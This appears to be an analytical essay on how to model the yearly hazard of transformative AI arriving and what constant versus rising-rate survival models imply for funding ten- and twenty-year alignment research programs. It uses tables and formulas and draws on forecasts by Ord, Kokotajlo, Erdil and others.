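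Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a chance of around 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. His median date for full automation was 2040. Ord had earlier quoted him as giving 2045 for the full automation of remote work, so Erdil too may have moved to an earlier date.

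| Forecast | Event | Chance | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | 38–92% |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, with no slowdown | 1 in 3 | 41% |
| Kokotajlo, 27 November | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% | Over 33% |
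| Erdil, 27 November | The same | About 20% | 11% |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation by 2040 | 50% | 5% |

Erdil's two figures are for different events, since full automation could happen gradually without any intelligence explosion. They therefore shouldn't be combined into one forecast whose rate falls from 11% to 4% after 2029.

Two other writers thought the reaction to METR's report had gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

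*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection. METR measured how fast AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that matches top experts at everything, because it may require data from fields where collecting them is slow. METR's report has no evidence on that step. The objection seems right, so someone could accept the new forecast for AI researchers and barely change their estimate of the yearly chance of transformative AI.

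The November forecasts are also less informative about slow research than they look, because they stop after a year or two. Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance that the deadline falls before 2028. The mathematicians' theory, due at the end of 2046, can be useful only in the other 35% of cases, so its value depends on the rate in the nineteen years after 2027. The program would have a 25% chance of finishing in time if that rate were 1.8% a year, Ord's rate for the distant future, but a 1.4% chance if it were 17% a year, Kokotajlo's highest rate in March. Most of the November forecasters haven't said enough about those years for a reader to choose between these rates.

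### A rate that rises and then falls

Ord's rate starts at 3.5%, rises to 6.7% and then falls to 1.8%. Kokotajlo's rises from 12% to 17% and then falls to 6%. The expert panel's rate also rises and then falls, but by much less. Greenblatt gave no date beyond five years, so his figures can show only the rise. Halstead's first period lasts more than three years, so its average could hide an early rise.

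Ord thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this form, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail. A forecaster might expect the rise because they think compute and algorithms will keep improving towards a threshold that probably isn't far off. They might also expect a later fall, because a long wait would suggest to them that scaling had run out or that the problem was harder than it looked. Neither the constant-rate model nor a simple rising-rate model includes both the rise and the fall.

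The hazard rate peaks later than the most likely year of arrival. The probability density f(t) equals h(t) × S(t), and S(t) is always falling, so when f peaks, h must still be rising to offset the fall in S. In Kokotajlo's March distribution, the most likely year was 2028, but the average hazard rate was highest in the presidential term that begins in 2029. If 2028 passes without transformative AI, a forecaster with this distribution should expect the hazard rate over the next year or two to be at least as high as before.

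Because of this shape, the value lost to a five-year delay depends on when the program would otherwise have finished. On Ord's figures, a program that takes ten years instead of five loses 29% of its expected value, while one that takes twenty years instead of fifteen loses 9%, or about 20% with the smoother tail. Under a constant yearly chance, the two losses would be equal.

### How far to trust these rates

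When a forecast gives only a few percentiles, the yearly chance it implies depends heavily on the reader's assumptions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports an average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in February 2026 of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. If "by" means before the year begins, the yearly chance is constant at 10%. If it means by the end of the year, the yearly chance rises from 7% to 10%.

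Long tails are even less certain. Ord's 90% within 100 years is a round number, and it's hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish it from 90% within 50 years or 200. With a constant rate after 2038, twenty-year survival would fall from 43% to 36% if the 90% mark came at 50 years, and rise to 47% if it came at 200. The ten-year figure wouldn't change, because it depends only on the percentiles up to 2038.

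The wording of the question can matter more than either. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours describes, the median date for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047. The researchers gave only a 20% chance that AI could automate all *occupations* by 2079, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. These answers imply constant yearly chances of 2.9% and 0.4%. The expert panel's forecast has a milder version of this problem, because a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text.

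Christiano's forecast, like the AI Futures Project's, leaves out the possibility that people will deliberately slow AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 if development goes at full speed, and a 30% chance that companies or governments slow it enough to prevent that. The chance before 2028 is then 35%, and the average rate falls from 61% to 38%.

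Forecasters also change their minds often, and by a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By December 2022 it was 2027, where it stayed until January 2025. It then moved later in steps, reaching December 2030 by January 2026. The constant yearly chance that gives each median is 15% for December 2022, 28% for January 2025 and 14% for January 2026. His implied yearly chance had returned to about its level of three years earlier, while his median had moved a little more than three years later. Someone who had assumed a constant yearly chance since December 2022 would have ended up with much the same forecast, without the jump to 28%.

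News coverage of this change was confused, partly because journalists compared different statistics. The year in the title AI 2027 was the forecast's most likely single year, but several outlets compared it with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. The most likely year also can't be used to calculate a hazard rate unless the forecaster gives the chance that AI arrives by then.

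AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. Expressed as a constant yearly chance, Kokotajlo's forecast rose from about 18% to 31%. He changed it partly because of measured progress on coding tasks, and partly because a new model impressed him so much that he cut the length of task an Automated Coder must handle from three years of human work to one.

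In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Greenblatt gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research and development. After looking at his numbers more closely, he said the comment hadn't described his views very accurately and moved to slightly longer timelines. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Other forecasters' numbers are probably no more stable.

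Forecasters are right to revise often when the evidence changes, but revisions this large mean that a funder shouldn't build a twenty-year plan around the difference between 12% and 17%. The largest revision came in November. The AI Futures Project now estimates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, but less than three months before that revision, even the most aggressive version of its model gave under a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because of the urgency, and warned that the new modelling might contain errors.

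### The forecasters' record

Over the past two years, forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress more often than they overestimated it, so a funder may not be able to treat the errors in their rates as mere noise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, but still expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to err towards optimism, and only slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

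Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. He had been more optimistic than most people about both tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

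AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. If the yearly chance were constant, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of a solution that early. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

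Cotra, whose biological anchors report had a median of around 2050 for transformative AI, had a similar experience in a shorter time. On 14 January, Cotra forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, and the best model at the time managed about five. By 5 March, the best estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Although the measurement was very noisy, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the forecast much too conservative.

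These misses are correlated. Todd gives two reasons for his. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he put many forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how steady progress shows up in test scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who made the first mistake would have underestimated progress on a dozen benchmarks at once. A dozen misses in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they seem, especially as Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

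Nearly all forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, except those with the highest yearly chances, who somewhat overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. In the year to February 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their dates two years later, just before a run of unexpectedly fast progress.

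It is also unclear how much an error about benchmarks should change estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Ord's threshold is civilisational change, which is closer to those effects than to performance on a mathematics test. Still, AI could become able to take over from humanity before it had much effect on employment, so the lack of large economic effects so far is only mildly reassuring.

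Ord could be making the same mistake as the forecasters Todd scored. If the true rates up to 2038 were twice those in his forecast, and the later rate were unchanged, the chance of finishing in time would fall from 57% to 33% for a ten-year program and from 43% to 22% for a twenty-year program.

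## Ten- and twenty-year programs under each model

The textbook chapter *Chapter 4 Probability Models in Survival Analysis* contrasts a candle with a fuse. If a candle burns for about five hours, it has much less time left after four hours than when it was new. A fuse blows when there is a power surge, so an old fuse is as good as a new one if it doesn't weaken with age. The constant-rate model treats the wait for transformative AI like the life of a fuse, and a rising-rate model like the life of a candle.

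To see how much the choice of model matters for a ten- or twenty-year program, a funder has to put numbers into both models. For the comparison to be meaningful, the models must have something in common, which could be today's hazard rate or the median date. The rising-rate model gives a twenty-year program worse odds in either case. It gives a ten-year program worse odds if the models share today's hazard rate, but better odds if they share the median date.

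### The same rate today

Suppose both models start at a rate of 3% a year. In the rising-rate model, the rate then grows at a continuous 10% a year, so it doubles about every seven years. This is the Gompertz form, which actuaries use for adult death rates:

h(t) = a × exp(gt),

where a is the rate today and g is its growth rate. Adding up the hazard from now to time t gives

H(t) = (a/g) × (exp(gt) − 1), and S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

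With a rising rate, a/g is 0.03/0.1, or 0.3. After ten years, exp(gt) is 2.718, so H is 0.3 × 1.718 = 0.515 and the survival probability is 60%. After twenty years, exp(gt) is 7.389, so H is 0.3 × 6.389 = 1.917 and the survival probability is 15%. With a constant rate, H is 0.3 after ten years and 0.6 after twenty, so the survival probabilities are 74% and 55%. The mathematicians' twenty-year program, worth 30 units with no deadline, is therefore worth 16.5 units under the constant rate and 4.4 under the rising one.

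The twenty-year figure is very sensitive to the growth rate. If the hazard grew at 5% a year instead of 10%, a ten-year program would have a 68% chance of finishing in time and a twenty-year program 36%. At 20% a year, the chances would be 38% and 0.03%. Few forecasters could defend a choice between 5% and 20%, so a rising curve of this kind is of little use for judging twenty-year programs unless something else narrows the range of growth rates. At 10% growth, allowing for uncertainty about the hazard's scale, as before, raises the twenty-year program's chance from 15% to 34%.

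Some of today's 3% yearly chance might come from unpredictable breakthroughs, whose rate doesn't grow. The Makeham form can model this by adding a constant to the Gompertz rate, as actuaries do to allow for accidental deaths. If breakthroughs account for 1% a year and the other 2% grows as before, a ten-year program has a 64% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and a twenty-year program has a 23% chance.

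### The same median

Suppose instead that both models share Ord's median of 2038, which was twelve years away when he published it. The constant rate is then ln(2)/12, or 5.8% a year. At that rate, a ten-year program has a 56% chance of finishing in time and a twenty-year program has a 31% chance.

For the rising rate, the Weibull form is convenient:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ), with h(t) = κ × λ^κ × t^(κ−1).

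The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve in time, and the shape κ controls how the rate changes. With a shape of 1, the rate is constant. Below 1 it falls, and above 1 it rises from zero. A shape of 2 makes the rate rise in a straight line. Setting S(12) to one half gives (12λ)² = ln 2, so

H(t) = 0.693 × (t/12)², and h(t) = 0.0096 × t.

The rising rate is 4.8% after five years, 9.6% after ten and 19% after twenty. At ten years, H is 0.481 and the survival probability is 62%, six percentage points higher than under the constant rate. At twenty years, H is 1.925 and the survival probability is 15%, less than half the constant-rate figure. The table shows both comparisons, calculated from the assumptions above.

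| Model | S(5) | S(10) | S(15) | S(20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate today: constant 3% | 86% | 74% | 64% | 55% |
| Same rate today: 3%, growing 10% a year | 82% | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Same median: constant 5.8% | 75% | 56% | 42% | 31% |
| Same median: rising in a straight line from zero | 89% | 62% | 34% | 15% |

When the models share a median, the shape makes little difference to a ten-year program. As κ goes from 1 to 3, its chance of finishing rises from 56% to 67%, because the program ends close to that median. Over the same range, the twenty-year program's chance falls from 31% to 4%.

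The median matters more to the twenty-year program if the rate is rising. According to the 80000_Hours summary of his July interview, Ord thinks transformative AI is "likely a decade away", which is probably a rounding of 2038. If the median were exactly ten years, the program's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives would fall from 31% to 25% under the constant rate, and from 15% to 6% under the straight-line one.

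The straight-line model describes the next few years poorly. It gives transformative AI only a 0.5% chance of arriving in the first year and an 11% chance within five years, about half of Ord's five-year figure. It is useful because it is the simplest model with a rising rate and a given median.

### Where the curves cross

The average hazard rate up to time t is the cumulative hazard H(t) divided by t. If the hazard rate keeps rising, so does this average, because each new year has a higher rate than the years before it. In the constant-rate model, the average never changes. A rising average can pass a fixed one only once, so the two survival curves cross only once after the start. The rising-rate model gives slow research better odds before that point, because it has accumulated less hazard, and worse odds afterward, because it has accumulated more.

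Two models with the same median date have the same survival probability, 50%, on that date. In the example, the rising yearly rate overtakes the constant one after six years, when the survival probability is 84% under the rising-rate model and 71% under the constant-rate model. The higher rates take another six years to close that gap. A program that takes less than twelve years is therefore more likely to finish before transformative AI arrives under the rising-rate model than under the constant-rate model, and a longer program is less likely to.

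If the constant and rising models have the same rate today, S starts at 1 in both but is lower under the rising model at every later time. A program of any length is therefore less likely to finish before transformative AI arrives under the rising model.

The two models cross at a different time if they are matched on a different quantity. Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*, use the fact that two such models with the same mean waiting time cross somewhere after the mean. The next table keeps the rising model at 3% growing by 10% a year, which gives a 60% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year ten and a 15% chance that it has not arrived by year twenty. Only the constant rate changes, according to the quantity being matched.

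| What the two models share | Constant rate | Years until the curves cross | S(10), constant | S(20), constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate today | 3.0% | 0 | 74% | 55% |
| Chance of AI within 5 years | 3.9% | 5 | 68% | 46% |
| Median | 5.8% | 12 | 56% | 31% |
| Mean wait | 8.2% | 17.5 | 44% | 19% |
| Chance of AI within 20 years | 9.6% | 20 | 38% | 15% |

Allowing for a rising rate either cuts a ten-year program's chances from 74% to 60% or raises them from 38% to 60%, depending on what is held fixed between the two models. A claim that rising rates are bad for slow research is therefore incomplete without that information. For most purposes, the median seems the best thing to match, since forecasters publish it and it usually falls within the period that matters. Matching today's rate makes sense for someone who has an estimate for the coming year and wants to know the effect of growth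 in the rate.

The crossing argument holds even if the hazard rate dips for a while, provided its average since the start never falls. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026), which presents a way to fit curves to a few percentiles, describes this broader class. Ord's forecast doesn't meet even this weaker condition, because his average rate climbs to 5.8% in 2038 and then declines. His 34% to 43% chance for a twenty-year program is therefore a little above the 31% from a constant rate with the same median. For somebody who shares his forecast, the constant-rate model slightly understates a twenty-year program's chance, and a model in which the rate rises forever greatly understates it.

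His earlier percentiles barely show this. The Gompertz curve in the first comparison also has a median of twelve years, and it gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and an 18% chance within five, where Ord gave 10% and about 20%. The curve matches his forecast almost perfectly up to 2038, yet it gives a twenty-year program less than half the chance that his full forecast does. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve and the hazard rate rises and then falls, can match the same three percentiles just as well, and it gives the twenty-year program a 32% chance.

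The same difficulty has come up in measurements of AI agents, where "failure" means going wrong partway through a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, Ord withdraws his earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to the data and found shape parameters of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, so in both cases the hazard falls as the task goes on. If a person and an AI each complete half of all one-hour tasks, the person should therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. But another two-parameter curve, the log-logistic, fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar in the middle, but their estimates of the task length that agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

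Hamilton had many task results and still couldn't determine the shape of the curve at its ends. A funder has perhaps three percentiles from each forecaster, and none of these is a measurement. According to the textbook chapter, the constant-rate model is "often misapplied for the sake of simplicity", partly because small samples don't have enough data to estimate a second parameter. With so little data, it is also hard to justify any particular rising curve.

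### Two yearly discounts

When both models have the same median, the survival discount for a ten-year program is 44% under the constant rate and 38% under the straight-line rate. For a twenty-year program, the discounts are 69% and 85%, respectively.

Funders often want a yearly figure, which could mean either of two rates. The average yearly discount, H(T)/T, is the constant rate that would produce the same total loss over T years. The marginal yearly discount, h(T), is the rate at which the program loses value if it finishes slightly later. The two are equal in the constant-rate model. In a rising-rate model the marginal discount is always larger, and for the straight-line rate it is exactly twice the average.

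| Maturity time | Constant 5.8%, both figures | Straight line: average | Straight line: one more year | Growing 10% a year: average | Growing 10% a year: one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.8% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 5.8% | 4.8% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| 15 years | 5.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| 20 years | 5.8% | 9.6% | 19.3% | 9.6% | 22.2% |

The average rate is the right figure for comparing a program with one that produces results immediately. For decisions about a program's length, such as whether to add a phase of testing, the right figure is the share of expected value lost by adding one more year. Under the straight-line model, extending a twenty-year program by three years lowers its expected value by 46%, because the yearly chance of transformative AI is highest in those years. Applying the average rate of 9.6% would put the loss at only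 25%.

Economists who let discount rates vary with time mostly have them decline, as Weitzman did, although most official guidelines still use constant rates, according to *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*. A funder who applied one of these declining schedules to alignment research would be assuming that the hazard rate falls. That assumption may be right for the 2040s on Ord's forecast, but for the next ten years it contradicts both his figures and the expected growth in compute.

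### Break-even multiples

For a twenty-year program to be worth as much as a five-year program, its results must be S(5)/S(20) times as valuable, after allowing for the chance of technical success. With a shared median, this break-even multiple is 0.749/0.315, or about 2.4, under the constant rate and 0.887/0.146, or about 6.1, under the straight-line rate.

| Model | 10 years against 5 | 15 years against 5 | 20 years against 5 |
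|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3% | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| 3%, growing 10% a year | 1.38 | 2.34 | 5.60 |
| Constant 5.8% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.38 |
| Straight line, median 12 years | 1.43 | 2.62 | 6.08 |

With a shared median, switching from the constant rate to the rising one raises the ten-year program's chance of finishing from 56% to 62%. It also raises the multiple the program needs to compete with a five-year program from 1.33 to 1.43, because the five-year program gains even more from the lower risk in the early years. A funder who makes this switch should therefore value ten-year programs more than before, but less relative to five-year ones.

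The multiples of 2.4 and 6.1 also depend on other assumptions. Adding an ordinary discount rate of 2% a year to the hazard raises them to 3.2 and 8.2. Giving unfinished work a tenth of its full value lowers 2.4 only to 2.0, but 6.1 to 3.9.

Ord's Forethought essay gives an example of a slow project that far exceeded a factor of six. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. Projects that recruit people can compound in this way, and so can new research fields. But Ord chose this example after it had succeeded, and the factor of six has to hold on average, including for organisations that never grew. A theory of how agents represent goals may not compound at all.

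### Starting late and finishing early

If the mathematicians start a year late, they finish in year 21 instead of year 20. If they save two years, they finish in year 18. The table shows how each change affects a program's expected value as judged today, when the models share a median of twelve years.

| Program length | One-year delay, constant rate | One-year delay, straight line | Two years faster, constant rate | Two years faster, straight line |
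|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −5.6% | −5.2% | +12% | +8% |
| 10 years | −5.6% | −9.6% | +12% | +19% |
| 20 years | −5.6% | −17.9% | +12% | +44% |

If both models instead start from a 3% yearly chance today, a one-year delay lowers the twenty-year program's expected value by 3% under the constant rate and 21% under the growing one. Speeding the program up by two years raises its expected value by 6% under the constant rate and 49% under the growing one.

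Under a rising rate, a one-year delay causes large losses because it pushes the end of the program into a later year, when AI is more likely to arrive. The idle year itself adds little to the loss, since the straight-line model gives AI only a 0.5% chance of arriving during the first year. Under the constant rate, the chance is the same every year, so the whole loss is the chance that AI arrives while nobody is working. A funder who thinks AI is unlikely to arrive next year therefore still has a reason to start slow programs now, and the reason is stronger if the rate is rising.

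These percentages can mislead a funder comparing programs, because 44% of a small number may be less than 12% of a large one. TsviBT's *The benefit of intervening sooner* measures the gain in absolute terms. Starting a plan n years sooner reduces the chance of ruin by roughly f × n, where f is today's estimate of the chance that AGI ruin falls in any one year around the time the plan would finish. The same rule applies to the mathematicians' speed-up. Around year 19, f is 3.2% a year in the straight-line model, so saving two years raises their chance of finishing by 6.4 percentage points, from 14.6% to 21%. Under the constant rate, f is 1.9% and the gain is 3.9 points. In units, the speed-up is worth 1.9 under the rising rate and 1.2 under the constant one, a much smaller difference than the one between 44% and 12%.

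In TsviBT's results, a lower yearly chance of AGI makes the absolute gain from starting earlier larger and the proportional gain smaller. For the plan that takes an average of 40 years, starting in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the chance of ruin by 1.8 percentage points if AGI has a 5% yearly chance, and by 3.1 points if it has a 3% chance. The proportional gain falls from a factor of 1.29 at 5% to 1.16 at 3%, but the plan is much more likely to finish at 3%. The percentage-point reductions assume that the amplified people would otherwise succeed and that ruin is certain without them, so TsviBT recommends scaling them down.

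In the straight-line model, saving a year brings the largest absolute gain, roughly 6 percentage points, to programs due in about ten years. The gain is 4.3 points for a program due in five years and 2.8 for one due in twenty. If saving a year costs the same in every program, money spent on speed might therefore do the most good in medium-length ones.

### Extending a short forecast to twenty years

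People often overestimate a twenty-year program's chance of finishing by applying a constant rate derived from a forecast for the next few years. Ord's figure for the first three years, for example, implies an average rate of 3.5% a year. Over twenty years, that rate gives the mathematicians a 50% chance of finishing, compared with at most 43% under his full forecast, 32% under the log-normal curve and 15% under the Gompertz curve.

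Engineers made the same mistake when testing equipment. To save time, they ran a batch of items only until some had failed, then divided the total running time by the number of failures to estimate the mean life. This method assumes a constant failure rate. It was widely used, and a US Department of Defense handbook had adopted it, when Barlow and Proschan examined how it performs if the rate rises. In that case, the test covers mostly the early part of each item's life, when failure is less likely, and the estimate is too high on average.

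In the worst case, every item fails at the same age. If an engineer tests 28 such items and stops when half have failed, all 28 will have run for a full lifetime, but the engineer divides the total running time by 14 and reports a mean life twice as long as the real one. Barlow and Proschan also mention unpublished work suggesting that constant-rate tests of the *median* remain fairly reliable when the rate isn't constant, while tests of very low or very high percentiles don't. This fits the survival tables above, where models with the same median give similar chances of survival at ten years but different ones at twenty.

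Assuming a constant yearly chance can also understate the time available for research. If Christiano's one-year chance of 1 in 3 applied every year, the mathematicians would have a 0.03% chance of getting twenty years before transformative AI, too low to justify their program. If the rate fell to 5.8% after the first year, they would have a 22% chance.

To avoid the mistake, one can ask forecasters for a probability near the date when the program would mature. For the mathematicians, this is the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2046. The answer will be rough, but it replaces a guess about the shape of the curve with a direct judgement about S(20).

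## Programs of uncertain length and the decision to continue

The mathematicians can't know that their theory will take exactly twenty years. They might have the key idea in year six, or still be stuck in year forty. A funder can allow for this by replacing the fixed maturity time T with a probability density g(t), which describes how likely the program is to finish around each time t. If it finishes at t, the chance that AI hasn't arrived by then is S(t), so the overall chance of finishing first is

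∫ g(t) × S(t) dt,

with the integral running over all future times. The formula treats the program's length and AI's arrival date as independent.

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.05, a yearly chance of 4.9%, and the program takes twenty years on average. If it takes exactly twenty years, it has a 37% chance of finishing before AI arrives. If it instead depends on a single insight that could come at any time, its length is exponentially distributed, like the wait for AI. The insight and AI are then equally likely to arrive in any given month, so the program has a 50% chance of finishing first.

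Now suppose the theory needs two insights, one after the other, each an exponential wait averaging ten years. The first insight has a rate of 0.1, so it comes before AI with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds. The hazard rate for AI doesn't change, so the second insight has the same odds, and the program's chance is 2/3 × 2/3 = 44%. For n equal stages with a total average length of m years, the chance is

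(1 + 0.05 × m/n)^(−n).

A program with ten stages averaging two years each, as in TsviBT's model, has a 39% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. This is close to the 37% chance for a program that takes exactly 20 years, because fast and slow stages partly cancel out, making the total length of a program with many stages fairly predictable.

Uncertainty about a program's length raises its chance of finishing before transformative AI here, because S(t) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If the program is equally likely to take ten years or thirty, its chance is 61% in the first case and 22% in the second, for an average of 41%, compared with 37% if it were certain to take twenty. Finishing ten years early adds 24 percentage points, while finishing ten years late subtracts only 14. Under a constant rate, S(t) bends upward everywhere, so more spread around the same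 average length never lowers the chance.

A moderate spread in program length makes little difference, though. The proportional gain is roughly half the variance of the length times the square of the hazard rate. With a standard deviation of five years, the gain is about 3%, which raises a 37% chance to 38%. The exponential wait also has more spread than most real programs. With an average of twenty years, it gives a 22% chance of finishing within five, when many programs would still be recruiting people and teaching them the problem. If the first ten years are unavoidable and the rest is an exponential wait averaging ten years, the program has a 40% chance of finishing in time.

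### Spread under a rising rate

The table compares the constant rate with the straight-line Weibull model, again with a median of twelve years.

| Average length | Hazard rate | Exact length | Two random stages | One exponential wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Constant 0.05 | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| 5 years | Straight line | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| 10 years | Constant 0.05 | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| 10 years | Straight line | 62% | 64% | 66% |
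| 20 years | Constant 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 50% |
| 20 years | Straight line | 15% | 35% | 44% |

When the yearly chance of transformative AI is rising, uncertainty about how long a program will take hurts the five-year program and helps the twenty-year one. The five-year program will probably finish in time if it stays on schedule, so uncertainty mainly adds the risk of a delay. The twenty-year program will probably be too late even on schedule, so a delay would do little harm and an early breakthrough could help a lot.

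The curvature of S(t) explains where the effect changes direction. Differentiating S(t) twice gives

S''(t) = (h² − h') × S(t),

where h' is the speed at which the hazard rate is rising. While h' is larger than h², the survival curve bends downward and a small amount of spread lowers the program's chance. Once h² is larger, the curve bends upward and spread helps. The switch comes in the year when AI is most likely to arrive, as seen from today, because that is when S(t) falls fastest. In the straight-line model this is just after year ten. With as much spread as an exponential wait, the switch comes sooner, at an average length of a little over eight years.

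Much of the gain for slow programs depends on a real possibility of finishing very early. If the twenty-year program can't finish in its first ten years, and the time it needs after that is again exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, its chance under the straight-line model is 27% instead of 44%. A funder who expects a rising rate should therefore ask the mathematicians how likely they are to finish within ten years, as well as how long they expect to take.

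### A review at year ten

Suppose the funder has paid for ten years of a program that takes exactly twenty, the work is on schedule, and transformative AI hasn't arrived. The chance of getting the remaining ten years is S(20) / S(10). The next table gives this chance for four models, two of which allow for uncertainty about the rate. One is the even mixture of constant rates of 2% and 15%, and the other is the rate that starts at 3% and grows by 10% a year but has an uncertain scale.

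| Model | First ten years, judged at the start | All twenty years, judged at the start | Next ten years, judged at year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.05 | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| Straight line | 62% | 15% | 24% |
| Rising, uncertain scale | 66% | 34% | 52% |
| Constant, either 2% or 15% | 52% | 36% | 69% |

The first three models give similar odds for the first decade, but their odds for the second range from 24% to 61%. On Ord's figures, the chance is 57% for the first decade and between 59% and 76% for the second, depending on how smoothly the hazard rate falls after 2038. A funder who was unsure of the hazard rate can treat the fact that AI hasn't arrived as evidence that the rate is lower, but a funder who was certain of the straight-line model can conclude only that the most dangerous years are about to begin.

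Even so, the halfway program has better odds than it had at the start under all four models. This has a useful consequence. Let C₁ and C₂ be the costs of the two decades, with the second paid only if AI hasn't arrived. Ignoring ordinary discounting, the program is worth starting if

V × q × S(20) ≥ C₁ + C₂ × S(10).

Dividing both sides by S(10) gives

V × q × S(20) / S(10) ≥ C₁ / S(10) + C₂.

The left side is the value of continuing at year ten, and the right side is more than C₂, the cost of continuing. So if a program was worth starting and is on schedule, it's worth continuing, however steeply the hazard rate has risen, provided the funder foresaw the rise. The funder has reason to stop only after learning something new, such as that the research has gone badly, that AI is closer than forecast, or that there is now a better use for the money.

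The forecasts of November 2026 were news of the second kind. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and urged most nontechnical people in AI safety to switch to work likely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. A median fifteen months away implies a constant rate of about 0.55 a year, which would give a program with three years to go a 19% chance of finishing in time. Jurkovic still wanted some people to work on alignment, in case superintelligence comes soon.

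### Paying in stages

A funder gains by keeping the option to stop, because new information can arrive during the work. Suppose the mathematicians' theory would be worth 100 units and each decade of work costs 3. By year ten, a review will show either that the approach is a dead end or that it has a 60% chance of success. The two findings are equally likely, so the overall chance of success is 30%, as before. The table compares the expected net value of paying for all twenty years at the outset with that of paying for ten and then deciding whether to continue.

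| Model | Pay for twenty years now | Pay for ten, then review |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.05 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Straight line | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Constant, either 2% or 15% | 4.8 | 7.0 |

Under the straight-line model, paying in stages makes the program barely worth funding, when it otherwise wouldn't be. But some of the saving comes from futures in which AI arrives during the first decade and the funder keeps the second payment, which may not be of much use by then. If the funder counts only the money the review saves by stopping dead ends, the program is worth −0.7.

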